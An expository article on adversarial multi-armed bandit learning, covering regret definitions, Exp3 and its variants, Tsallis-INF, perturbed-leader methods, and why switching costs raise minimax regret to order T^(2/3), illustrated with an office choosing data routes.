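# Exploration and Exploitation in Adversarial Bandits, and the Cost of Switching Strategies Too Often

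## The learning problem when payoffs follow no fixed distribution

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options, or arms, and sees only that arm's payoff. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler who must repeatedly decide which of several machines to play. The subject dates from Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor uses the results from previous patients to choose a treatment for the next one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, add modern uses such as placing advertisements on a web page and routing packets through a network.

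As a running example, an office sends a large batch of data to another city every day over one of four routes. Each evening it learns how long the transfer took on the route it used, but never how long the other three would have taken. Each day is a round, each route is an arm, and the number of days, T, is the horizon. The loss of a route on a given day is a number from 0 (fast) to 1 (slow), and the office wants a small total loss. Many papers count rewards instead, which is equivalent because a reward of x is a loss of 1 − x. An arm can also be a whole strategy, such as a rule for splitting traffic by the hour. The learner acts on a hypothesis, which is a candidate answer to the question of which arm or strategy is best.

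Exploitation means using the route that looks best so far, and exploration means trying another to learn about it. Either can increase the office's losses. Suppose route A has an average loss of 0.4 and route B, which the office has never tried, has an average loss of 0.3. An office that always takes A loses an average of 0.1 more per day than it would on B, and it can't discover the mistake by observing A alone. But if routes C and D have average losses of 0.8, each day spent testing one of them adds an average of 0.5 more loss than a day on B.

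### Where averages and confidence intervals stop working

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem its classical form, in which each arm has its own unknown probability distribution and every payoff is an independent draw from it. For two arms, he proposed that the learner fix in advance a sparse list of test rounds for each arm and play the arm with the higher average so far in all other rounds. The test rounds become an ever smaller share of the total, and Robbins used the law of large numbers to prove that the average payoff per round converges to that of the better arm.

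In 1985, Lai and Robbins showed that the learner's expected shortfall over T rounds, compared with always playing the best arm, must eventually grow like the logarithm of T, and they gave rules that achieve this rate. Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* describes a simple rule of this type. In round t, the learner takes each arm's average reward, adds a margin proportional to √(ln t / n), where n is the number of times it has played that arm, and picks the arm with the highest sum. A rarely played arm has a wide margin, so the learner tries it again. With independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of √(ln t / (2n)), the sum falls below the arm's true mean with probability at most 1/t. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives roughly ln T, which explains the logarithm.

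This reasoning works only if each arm has a true mean and the rounds in which the learner sampled an arm are representative of the rest. Both conditions may fail for network routes. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) used routing as the motivating example in *Gambling in a rigged casino* because a stationary distribution is unlikely to describe the costs, and the right statistical assumptions may be difficult or impossible to find.

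The confidence rule can fail badly on a table of losses that puts a 1 each day on whichever of the four routes the rule is about to choose, and a 0 on the other three. Every route the office tries has a loss of 1, so the observed averages tie, the margin alone decides, and the rule takes the routes in turn. Each observed average stays at 1 while the margin shrinks with more data. After 1,000 days the rule has tried each route 250 times and the margin is about 0.12, so it treats every route as having an average loss of at least 0.88. The actual average for each route over all 1,000 days is 0.25.

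### Why the learner has to randomise

The same trick defeats every deterministic learner, meaning one whose next choice is fully determined by what it has seen. Anyone who knows the learner's rule can simulate it in advance. They find the arm it plays in round 1, give that arm a loss of 1 and the others 0, feed the result back to the rule, and repeat this for every later round. This fixes the whole table of losses before play begins, and the learner loses T. Each round contains exactly one loss of 1, so the losses of the K arms add up to T, and the best arm loses at most T/K. With four routes and 1,000 days, the office loses 1,000, while the best single route would have lost at most 250.

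*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) states this as a theorem for learners that see the losses of all arms, so better feedback does not solve the problem. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls it Cover's impossibility result and notes that confidence rules are deterministic, so their guarantee for independent payoffs does not carry over to arbitrary ones. Robbins's scheduled test rounds have the same weakness, because an environment that makes the better arm look poor in exactly those rounds will keep the learner away from it.

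The construction fails if the learner draws its arm from a probability distribution, because whoever writes the table may know the distribution but cannot know the draw. On the table above, an office that picked a route uniformly at random every day would expect to lose 250, the same as the best route. But uniform draws don't work well in general. If one route always has loss 0 and the other three always have loss 1, the expected loss stays at 0.75 a day. The learner has to give higher probability to arms that have done well while keeping its choice uncertain, as in Exp3, the algorithm that Auer and his co-authors built for this purpose.

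Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced the adversarial bandit problem in a 1995 paper. The learner makes no statistical assumption about payoffs and knows only the range they lie in. The paper proved that a randomised learner can keep its shortfall against the best arm over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3). The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), reduced this to the order of √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of arms, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Game theorists had studied the problem earlier and largely separately. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that in 1968 Baños studied repeated play of an unknown game in which the player sees only its own payoff, and that this is exactly the adversarial bandit problem with an opponent who reacts.

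### Regret and the choice of benchmark

The shortfall has a name, regret. Write ℓ_t(i) for the loss of arm i in round t and i_t for the arm the learner plays. The regret after T rounds is

Σ ℓ_t(i_t) − min over i of Σ ℓ_t(i),

with both sums running over all T rounds. It is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight. Since the learner draws its arms at random, regret is itself a random quantity, and theorems bound either its expectation or the value that it stays below with high probability. A learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that regret divided by T goes to zero: the learner's average loss per round then approaches, or beats, that of the best arm.

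Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible learner on the loss sequence that is worst for it. It measures how hard a version of the problem is regardless of the algorithm, so comparing minimax regret with and without a condition such as switching costs shows whether that condition makes learning harder.

The best achievable regret depends on what the learner sees. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the arm it played. Mansour and Vardi (2011), in *Multiarmed Bandit in the Adversarial Model*, give the example of a driver who knows how long today's road to work took but not how long the others would have taken. Under full information, the learner sees the losses of all arms after each round, like an investor who buys one stock but can read every stock's closing price. Slivkins shows that the best achievable regret with full information is of order √(T ln K). Bubeck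 and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with bandit feedback no learner can guarantee regret below (1/20)√(KT).

The proof of that lower bound uses an example in which every arm pays off like a fair coin, except one whose chance of paying is higher by √(K/T). At least one arm gets no more than T/K plays, which are too few to tell a fair coin from one with so small an edge. If that arm is the good one, the learner misses it in most rounds and loses √(K/T) each time, or about √(KT) over the horizon. The payoffs in this argument are independent draws, so the √T rate does not depend on an adversary. Auer and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with the logarithmic rate of Lai and Robbins by noting that Lai and Robbins held the distributions fixed as T grew, whereas here the gap between the arms shrinks.

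For a fixed number of arms, hiding the losses of the arms the learner didn't choose raises the minimax regret by a constant factor but does not change the exponent on T.

A stricter benchmark would be the best arm in each round, but no learner can guarantee a loss close to it when losses are arbitrary. Suppose that each day a fair lottery picks one of the four routes to have loss 0, and the other three have loss 1. Past results don't help predict the next day, so any learner, randomised or not, has an expected loss of 0.75 a day. The best choice in each round loses nothing, so the expected gap after T days is 0.75T. A learner can match the best single arm because that arm is fixed for the whole sequence, so evidence about which one it is accumulates.

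Low regret does not always mean low loss. If route A is fast from January to June and slow from July to December, and route B is the reverse, always taking the same route means slow trips for about half the year. An office that switches between routes and has just as many slow trips has no regret against either route, even though switching once from A to B at the start of July would have avoided nearly all of them. The benchmark suits problems in which one arm is good over the whole horizon.

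### Environments that react to the learner

Researchers call the source of the losses an adversary, whether it is an opponent or ordinary network congestion. An oblivious adversary fixes all losses before play begins. An adaptive adversary can make the losses in a round depend on the arms the learner played earlier. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), two papers on attaching reliability guarantees to predictions, both present learners designed for the adaptive case. The distinction matters only for learners that randomise, because an oblivious adversary can compute all of a deterministic learner's choices before play begins.

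Slivkins gives everyday examples of adaptive environments. Visitors to a website get used to a new layout and grow dissatisfied with the old one. A discount brings in buyers who come to like the product, recommend it, and would later pay full price.

Regret is hard to interpret in such settings, and Auer and colleagues called its definition there "a bit strange" in 1995. Suppose other firms copy the office's route a day later, so that any route it used yesterday is crowded today. An office that alternates between routes A and B never meets the crowd. Route C also has a recorded loss of 0 every day, so it counts as a perfect arm in the regret formula. But if the office had always taken C, it would have met the crowd from the second day on. Policy regret, a later definition, accounts for this by comparing the learner's loss with what a fixed strategy would have lost if the learner had followed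 it throughout.

### What "switching hurts" can mean

In the basic problem, with an oblivious adversary and no penalty for changing arms, frequent switching does not by itself increase regret. The learner's total payoff is a sum of table entries, one per round, and each entry depends only on the arm played in that round. The 2002 guarantee for Exp3, an expected regret of at most 2.63√(TK ln K), therefore has no term for the number of switches.

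Robbins's paper gives an older example with independent payoffs. A player tosses one of two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. One rule is to keep the coin after heads and change it after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin. The worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads with probability 0.586. On that pair, the player changes coins after about 59 per cent of tosses. Picking a coin at random and keeping it for ever loses 29.3 cents a toss on the same pair, and 50 cents on its own worst pair. Alternating on every toss loses the same amount as never changing. The first rule does better because its switches respond to results, not because of how many it makes.

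Switching starts to hurt when something in this picture changes, and the phrase covers three different changes.

The learner may also incur a cost for each switch. If the office must reconfigure its equipment whenever it changes route, its total is the sum of its losses plus a switching cost, usually one unit, for each round in which it plays a different arm from the round before. Randomising protects the learner against losses chosen by an adversary, but it can also add many switching costs. An office that draws uniformly from four routes changes route on three days out of four, on average. The switching cost changes neither the losses themselves nor what the learner can infer from them.

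Some strategies may also perform well only after the learner has held them for a while. Suppose a route becomes fast on the third consecutive day of use, once the equipment along it has adjusted. An office that changes route every day sees only slow first days, so its averages don't measure how the routes perform under steady use. Even with no fee for switching, the learner suffers higher losses and collects misleading evidence about the routes. An adaptive adversary is the natural model here because the losses depend on the learner's past choices. This dependence can also favour switching, as in the example of the office with the copying neighbours.

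Other papers count the benchmark's switches instead of the learner's. An office that wants to do as well as "A until June, then B" compares itself with a sequence of arms. Auer and colleagues measure the hardness of such a sequence by roughly the number of times it changes arm, and Cesa-Bianchi defines it exactly as one plus the number of changes. For sequences whose hardness is at most H, with H known in advance, the regret bound is of order √(HKT ln(KT)). With four arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is about 650 for a benchmark that never changes and about 2,100 for one that changes nine times. At about 235 changes it reaches 10,000, the most that any learner could lose, and so guarantees nothing. Later work calls regret against a changing benchmark switching regret. It does not penalize the learner's own switches, and a learner that tries to follow a changing benchmark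 may well have to switch more.

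## Algorithms that learn without assumptions about payoffs

Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, and most later algorithms modify parts of it. Auer and colleagues adapted it from Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire designed for learners with full information. Hedge scores every arm after every round, but a bandit learner sees only one payoff per round, so Exp3 estimates the others.

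### Exp3 step by step

The original version works with rewards between 0 and 1, so for the office that sends data over four routes, a fast transfer has a reward near 1. Exp3 keeps a positive weight w_i for each arm i, and all weights start at 1. Its one parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the learner explores. Each round has four steps:

1. Give each arm i the probability p_i = (1 − γ) × w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K) + γ/K.
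2. Draw one arm at random from these probabilities and play it.
3. Estimate the reward of the played arm as its observed reward divided by its probability. Estimate the reward of every other arm as 0.
4. Multiply each arm's weight by exp(γ × estimate / K).

The weights make arms that have done well more likely to be chosen. The added γ/K guarantees every arm a minimum probability. Without it, the learner could stop choosing an arm whose early rewards were small and miss large rewards later.

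With two arms and γ = 0.2, each arm starts with a probability of 0.5. If the learner draws arm 1 and receives a reward of 1, the estimate for arm 1 is 1/0.5 = 2, and its weight becomes exp(0.2 × 2/2) = e^0.2, or about 1.22. The weight of arm 2 stays at 1. In the next round, arm 1 has a probability of 0.8 × 1.22/2.22 + 0.1, which is about 0.54.

If the learner now draws arm 2 and again receives 1, the estimate is 1/0.46, or about 2.17, and the weight of arm 2 rises to about 1.24. The probability of choosing arm 1 falls back to just under 0.50. Each arm has succeeded in its only try, but arm 2 gets slightly more credit because the learner was less likely to choose it.

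### An unbiased estimate and its variance

The division in step 3 makes the estimate correct on average. If an arm has reward x and probability p, its estimate is x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to p × x/p = x. This holds for every arm in every round, including arms the learner rarely plays. The method needs no statistical assumptions about how the rewards are generated, because the only randomness in the calculation is the learner's own draw.

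The estimate is also noisy, with variance x²(1/p − 1). For a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.5, the estimate is either 0 or 2 and the variance is 1. At a probability of 0.01, the estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, and the variance is 99. A learner can reduce this noise only by playing weak arms more often, which lowers its reward. The minimum probability γ/K keeps every estimate below K/γ, which is 10 in the example with two arms, but it requires the learner to pick an arm uniformly at random in a fraction γ of all rounds.

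### Why the regret grows like √T

Auer and colleagues prove the regret bound by following W, the sum of all the weights, and bounding its growth from both sides.

W is never smaller than the weight of any single arm j, and that weight is the exponential of γ/K times arm j's total estimated reward. Since W starts at K, the logarithm of W must rise by at least

(γ/K) × (total estimated reward of arm j) − ln K.

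But W can grow only about as fast as the learner earns. In a round where the learner receives reward r and the estimates add up to S, the logarithm of W rises by at most

[(γ/K) × r + (e − 2)(γ/K)² × S] / (1 − γ).

The term with S corrects for the upward curve of the exponential function. It comes from the squares of the estimates, so their variance affects the proof through this term. The inequality used to derive it requires γ/K times each estimate to be at most 1, which the minimum probability ensures.

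If some arm did well, W must have become large, and it could have done so only if the learner earned a lot. Combining the two bounds and averaging over the learner's draws replaces the estimates with true rewards. Writing G for the total reward of the best arm, the result is

expected regret ≤ γG + (e − 2)γG + (K ln K)/γ.

The term γG is the regret from choosing without regard to past payoffs, (e − 2)γG is the regret from noisy estimates, and (K ln K)/γ is the regret from starting with equal weights and moving away from them slowly. A larger γ increases the first two terms and reduces the last. Because G is at most T, the learner can balance them by setting γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), which makes their sum at most 2.63√(TK ln K).

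For four routes and 10,000 days, this gives γ of about 0.018 and a regret of at most about 620, or 0.06 a day. Each route has at least a 0.45 per cent chance of being chosen each day, so the office takes each one on about 45 days through blind choices alone.

The factor K inside the square root comes from bandit feedback. The analysis for full information also has a correction term, but it averages the squares of the true rewards, which can't exceed 1. With bandit feedback, dividing by the probabilities lets this average reach K. Without the factor K, the bound would have the full-information rate of √(T ln K).

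Setting γ this way requires knowing T. Auer and colleagues also give a version, Exp3.1, that doesn't require this. It starts with a guess of the best arm's total reward, and whenever the estimates outgrow the guess, it multiplies the guess by four and restarts Exp3. For any horizon, its regret is at most 10.5√(GK ln K) plus terms that depend only on K.

### The matching lower bound

No learner can do much better than Exp3, because the lower bound of (1/20)√(KT) from the previous section differs from the Exp3 bound only by a constant and a factor of √(ln K). The proof of the lower bound relies on the claim that T/K plays are too few to detect a small edge. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, make this claim precise with an example in which the arms differ by a small gap Δ but share the same noise in each round.

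In their base case, arm 1 loses Δ less than every other arm. In the alternative case, some other arm i loses 2Δ less than it does in the base case, so it beats arm 1 by Δ. The learner can tell the two cases apart only by playing arm i. In the base case, there is an arm i that the learner plays at most T/(K − 1) times on average. Each play adds evidence in proportion to Δ², so the total evidence is at most of order TΔ²/K. If Δ is about √(K/T), this limit is a constant that doesn't depend on T, and the learner has a fixed chance of mistaking one case for the other. The √(KT) bound then follows as before.

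With full information, the same example is trivial because the noise is common to all arms, so the learner can identify the best arm after one round. A bandit learner sees only the noisy loss of the arm it chose, so it cannot cancel the noise by comparing arms within a round. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore conclude that neither having an arm that is best in every round nor having a narrow range of losses within each round lowers the worst-case regret under bandit feedback. Both conditions help a learner with full information.

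### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The Exp3 bound limits the regret averaged over the learner's random draws. An office that runs the algorithm once may do much worse. Auer and colleagues point out that the variance of a single estimate can be of order √T, so the variance of the total over T rounds is about T^(3/2), and the regret in one run might be as large as T^(3/4). Over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 100.

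Exp3.P adds a bonus to every arm's estimated reward in each round to keep a good arm from dropping out of play after a run of unlucky draws. The bonus is proportional to one over the arm's probability, so it is largest for the arms the learner knows least about. It turns each arm's estimated total into an upper confidence bound, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's estimated total is below its true total. With the same probability, the regret is of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)).

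Exp3.P still makes the learner choose an arm uniformly at random about √(KT) times, which adds a lot of loss if most arms are bad. Researchers widely believed that high-probability guarantees required this forced exploration until *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) showed that they do not. Neu's algorithm, Exp3-IX, works with losses and sets no minimum probability for choosing an arm. It divides the observed loss by p + γ instead of p, where γ is now a small constant in the estimate, not an exploration rate. Kocák and co-authors had introduced this "implicit exploration" for a related problem. *Bandits on graphs and structures* describes it as "merely pretending to explore", because it reduces the variance by distorting the loss estimates instead of the choice of arms.

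For four routes and 10,000 days, Neu's setting of γ is about 0.004. A loss of 1 on a route with probability 0.5 then produces an estimate of 1.98 instead of 2. On a route with probability 0.01, the estimate is about 71 instead of 100. The estimates are too low on average, mostly for rarely played arms, which makes the learner slightly optimistic about those arms, much like the bonus in Exp3.P.

In a short proof, Neu considers the exponential of 2γ times the amount by which each arm's estimated total loss exceeds its true total. The expected value of this exponential is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Summing these probabilities over the K arms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's total loss is overestimated by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

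If the learner knows δ in advance, the bound is 2√(2TK ln(K/δ)), compared with 5.15√(TK ln(K/δ)) for the best earlier result. With four routes, 10,000 days and 95 per cent confidence, these come to about 1,180 and 2,160. A single guarantee for all values of δ is weaker, because ln(1/δ) is then outside the square root. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved that any algorithm with expected regret of order √(KT) must have this weaker dependence on δ for some loss sequence.

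Many papers bound pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that has the lowest loss averaged over the random draws. Regret itself compares the learner with the best arm in each run. Pseudo-regret equals expected regret if the environment fixes all losses in advance, but the two can differ if an adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's choices. Suppose the learner picks its first arm by a coin toss between two, and from then on the arm it picked always has loss 1 and the other always has loss 0. Averaged over the toss, each arm loses about T/2, so a learner that soon finds the good arm has a pseudo-regret of about −T/2. Yet in every run one arm has almost no loss, and the learner has not beaten it. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) states the general point that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maximum, so a bound on pseudo-regret does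 not bound expected regret.

Against an oblivious adversary, the best possible high-probability bound on regret is of order √(KT ln(1/δ)). Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, proved that against an adaptive adversary, which can react to the learner's choices, the best possible bound is of order √(KT ln(K/δ)) for small δ and long horizons. No algorithm can therefore remove the extra ln K.

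### Choosing among many strategies

An office may want to compare whole strategies for choosing routes, such as "use A on weekdays and C at weekends". It could treat each of N strategies as an arm and run Exp3 on them, but the regret bound would be of order √(TN ln N). With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 days, the bound is about 21,800, which is more than the office could lose.

Exp4, also by Auer and colleagues, can learn about many strategies from a single trip, because many strategies recommend the same route. In each round, every strategy assigns a probability to each arm. Exp4 keeps a weight for each strategy, averages their recommendations using these weights, and draws an arm from the resulting distribution. It then estimates the reward of the played arm as Exp3 does, and updates each strategy's weight using this estimate and the probability that the strategy gave to that arm.

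The regret against the best strategy is of order √(TK ln N), so it grows much more slowly with the number of strategies N than with the number of arms K. In the example, the bound with the constant 2.63 is about 1,380, and a million strategies would raise it only to about 1,950. The theorem requires the pool to include a strategy that gives all arms equal probability, which the office can always add. Neu's Exp4-IX uses implicit exploration to get a similar bound that holds with high probability.

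Computing time still grows with the number of strategies, because the learner updates every weight in every round. And if a strategy works only after several consecutive days of use, the rewards Exp4 credits to it don't show what it would have achieved by itself, because other strategies also influenced the choices on those days.

### Removing the logarithm

The remaining factor of √(ln K) between the Exp3 bound and the lower bound comes from the exponential weights. In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck removed it for oblivious adversaries by using a different family of weights. Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) belongs to this family and is now the usual reference point.

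Both algorithms fit a scheme called follow-the-regularised-leader. In each round, the learner picks the probabilities that minimise its estimated total loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few arms. The penalty becomes relatively weaker as evidence accumulates. If the penalty is the negative Shannon entropy, Σ p_i ln p_i, the solution is the exponential weights of Exp3. Tsallis-INF uses a penalty proportional to −Σ √p_i, and the probability of arm i in round t becomes

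p_i = t / (L_i − x)²,

where L_i is the estimated total loss of arm i so far and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner can find x in a few steps of Newton's method.

An arm that falls behind loses probability much more slowly under Tsallis-INF than under exponential weights. Suppose there are two arms and, after 10,000 rounds, one has an estimated total loss 1,000 higher than the other's. Exponential weights with the usual learning rate gives that arm a probability of about 1 in 4,100, while Tsallis-INF gives it about 1 in 120.

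The regret of such an algorithm again has two parts, one from starting with equal probabilities and one from the variance of the estimates. For exponential weights, the first is proportional to ln K and the second to K. For the square-root penalty, both are proportional to √K. The variance part is smaller here because weak arms get more probability, which makes their estimates less noisy. Balancing the two parts makes the regret proportional to the square root of their product, which is √(K ln K) for exponential weights and √K for the square-root penalty.

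Zimmert and Seldin's pseudo-regret bound for Tsallis-INF is 4√(KT) + 1, and the learner does not need to know T. The bound improves on Exp3's only when K is large enough. With four routes and 10,000 days, it is about 800, compared with 620 for Exp3. It becomes smaller than the original Exp3 bound at about 11 arms. Neu cites a sharper pseudo-regret bound for the loss version of Exp3, √(2TK ln K), and the Tsallis-INF bound is smaller than that one only above about 3,000 arms. The comparison favours Exp3 somewhat, because both of its bounds assume that the learner knows the horizon. Tsallis-INF's more important advantage is its behaviour when the losses are not adversarial.

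### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A reasonable objection is that few environments are adversarial. If the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions, regret can grow logarithmically in T, and an algorithm built for the worst case seems to give up this slower growth. With two arms whose average losses differ by Δ = 0.1, the logarithmic rate ln T/Δ is about 140 after a million rounds, while √(KT) is about 1,400.

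Early attempts to get both rates were complicated. In 2012 Bubeck and Slivkins proposed an algorithm that starts by assuming the losses are random, keeps testing that assumption, and changes permanently to an adversarial algorithm if the assumption fails. In 2014 Seldin and Slivkins instead modified Exp3, adding exploration so that the learner could estimate the gaps between arms, but its regret on random losses grew like (ln T)³. A later refinement reduced this to (ln T)².

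Tsallis-INF needs neither a test nor added exploration. With the same settings, its pseudo-regret on random losses with one best arm is at most about Σ 4 ln T/Δ_i, where Δ_i is the gap between arm i and the best arm and the sum runs over all the other arms. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the full bound, including lower-order terms, is about 750, while the adversarial bound is about 5,660.

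The inverse-square rule explains why this works. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ has a total loss about Δt higher than the best arm, so its probability is roughly t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Zimmert and Seldin show that logarithmic regret requires this rate of exploration. Exploring more would itself add too much regret, and exploring less would make the learner too likely to settle on the wrong arm. Other members of the same family reach this rate only when given the gaps in advance.

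The proof uses the regret to bound itself. Up to constants, the regret is at most the sum of √(p/t) over all rounds and all inferior arms, where p is the probability of the arm in round t. For random losses, the regret also equals the sum of Δp over the same rounds and arms. Twice the upper bound minus this exact expression is therefore also an upper bound on the regret, and it is a sum of terms of the form 2√(p/t) − Δp. Each term is at most 1/(Δt) for any p, so the sum over T rounds is at most about ln T/Δ for each arm.

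This argument also covers environments between the two extremes. If an attacker changes the losses by a total of C in an otherwise random environment, the pseudo-regret rises by order C, and for larger C the bound grows only like √C. The average losses of all routes may also drift from day to day, as long as the gaps between them stay the same. In simulations with such drift, standard methods for random losses had almost linear regret.

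Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret on random losses cannot also have the best possible high-probability regret against an adversary, or the best possible expected regret against an adaptive adversary. Tsallis-INF does not contradict this because its guarantee is for pseudo-regret. So the objection has a good answer for an office that cares about average performance in an environment that doesn't react, but a weaker one for an office that needs assurance about a single run.

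### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

The learner can also randomise without computing probabilities. In each round of follow-the-perturbed-leader, it subtracts fresh random noise from each arm's estimated total loss and plays the arm with the lowest result. The further an arm's estimated loss is above the lowest, the less often the learner plays it. As Lee, Ito and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, the method is identical to Exp3 if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially.

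The learner still needs the probability of its choice to estimate the loss, but there is usually no formula for that probability. It can instead use geometric resampling, which *Importance weighting without importance weights* (2015) analyses. After playing an arm, the learner simulates new draws of the noise until the same arm is chosen again. The number of draws is an unbiased estimate of 1/p, where p is the arm's probability. For example, an arm with probability 0.05 takes 20 draws on average. Capping the number of draws saves time but makes the loss estimates slightly too low on average.

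Removing the factor of √(ln K) requires noise that is occasionally very large, for the same reason that Tsallis-INF gives weak arms more probability. Honda and co-authors showed in 2023 that if the probability of the noise exceeding x falls off like 1/x², regret is of order √(KT) against an adversary and of order ln T on random losses. The 2025 paper extended this result to noise that can also be negative, as long as large negative values are much rarer than large positive ones. When both tails are equally heavy, the result holds for two arms. For three or more, the paper gives a case where a condition required by the standard proof fails, but it is not known whether the result itself fails.

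Lee, Honda and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*, widened the choice to Pareto noise with any tail exponent above 1. Their learner adjusts the scale of the noise using simple stand-ins for the unknown probabilities, computed from each arm's rank and its distance from the leader. The adversarial bound has the optimal order √(KT). On random losses, the bound is of order K ln T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. This can be considerably weaker than the Tsallis-INF bound, which depends on the sum of 1/Δ_i. With four arms and gaps of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, K/Δ_min is 400, while the sum is 104. They also applied the method to combining N strategies, where the adversarial bound is √(KT) ln N, a factor of √(ln N) above the best regularised methods. However, the perturbed version is faster because it never solves an optimisation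 problem, and its average computing time per round is of order K ln K.

### Bounds that shrink when the best arm is good

Choosing among four routes over 10,000 days is easier if one is almost always fast. Small-loss bounds reflect this by replacing T with L*, the total loss of the best arm. If the best route's total loss is only 100, √(KL*) is 20, whereas √(KT) is 200. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved that no algorithm can improve on the order √(KL*), but for years every practical algorithm had an extra logarithm in its bound. In 2020, Bubeck and Sellke showed that an algorithm without this logarithm must exist, but their argument did not construct one.

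*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret…* (Zhang, October 2026) gave an explicit algorithm that does not need to know L* or T. Its pseudo-regret is of order √(KL*) + K against an adversary and Σ ln T/Δ_i when losses are random and there is a single best arm. As of late 2026, this is the strongest combination of the two guarantees.

Zhang's algorithm modifies Tsallis-INF, whose proof can't bound the total variance by the learner's total loss. Suppose an arm with probability 0.0001 has a loss of 1 in some round and every other arm has no loss. The learner's expected loss is 0.0001, but the variance term in the proof is proportional to the square root of the probability, 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. The modified algorithm subtracts some probability from every arm, which leaves the least likely arms at zero, and then rescales the rest. It also adds implicit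 exploration to the loss estimates and bases the size of each update on the learner's loss so far instead of the number of rounds. A high-probability version remains an open problem.

### Why nearly equal arms keep the learner switching

These algorithms do not limit how often the learner switches arms. They draw an arm at random in every round, regardless of which arm was played last. With two arms whose probabilities p and 1 − p change slowly, the learner switches, on average, in a fraction of about 2p(1 − p) of rounds, which is half of them when p = 0.5.

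When one arm is clearly better, the learner soon switches less often. With two arms and a horizon of T = 10,000 rounds, Exp3 chooses each arm with a probability of at least about 0.45 per cent. A learner that has settled on the better arm therefore still leaves it and returns occasionally, making about 90 switches over the whole horizon. The number of switches is of order √T, like the regret.

The algorithm keeps switching between nearly equal arms for much longer, because telling apart two arms whose average losses differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² rounds. If two routes have average losses of 0.50 and 0.51, and the estimates under Tsallis-INF equal their expected values, the probability of choosing the worse route is still about 39 per cent after 1,000 days and 22 per cent after 10,000. At 10,000 days, the office is still changing route on about one day in three. The probability of choosing the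 worse route falls below 1 per cent only after a million days.

In the first 10,000 days, the office changes route about 4,000 times. Yet always taking the worse route would have added only 100 to its total loss compared with always taking the better one. The algorithm does not need to stop switching to keep regret small, because choosing the wrong route adds so little loss. In the lower-bound example, where the gap is about √(K/T), the arms remain hard to distinguish until the end, and the number of changes grows in proportion to T.

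This behaviour is harmless when switching is free and losses don't depend on past choices. If every change added one unit of loss, the office would incur about 4,000 units to avoid a loss of at most 100. It could switch less often by keeping each draw for a block of days, but it would then collect less varied evidence about the routes.

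## The proof that switching costs make bandit learning harder

If an office loses one unit each time it changes route, it has a reason to change less often, but it can compare two routes only by switching between them. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Koren and colleagues, 2014) proved that no algorithm can avoid this conflict, and that it makes adversarial bandits harder by more than a constant factor.

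They consider an oblivious adversary and a switching cost of one unit. If the learner makes M switches, its regret is

Σ ℓ_t(i_t) + M − min over i of Σ ℓ_t(i).

The benchmark plays one arm throughout, so it has no switching costs. The minimax regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(KT) without switching costs. For four arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two rates are about 15,900 and 2,000. Their ratio is (T/K)^(1/6), which doubles each time the horizon grows 64-fold.

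Dekel and colleagues proved that for every learner, there is a table of losses on which its regret is at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log T. Arora, Dekel and Tewari had already shown in 2012 that a learner can reach about this rate by playing the same arm throughout each block of rounds. In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) found the exact rate, closing the remaining logarithmic gap.

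When switching is free, a learner can keep its regret to the order of √T with either full information or bandit feedback. With switching costs, a learner that sees every loss can still achieve this rate, but the result shows that a bandit learner can't do better than about T^(2/3).

### The cost of telling two arms apart

Suppose the losses of two arms always differ by Δ, and the learner doesn't know which arm is better. Suppose also that it can learn about the difference only by switching arms, and that each switch gives it one reading of the difference with a random error of about 1. The average of n readings has an error of about 1/√n, so the learner needs about 1/Δ² switches to tell which arm is better. If it never finds out, it may play the worse arm in all T rounds, which adds ΔT to its loss.

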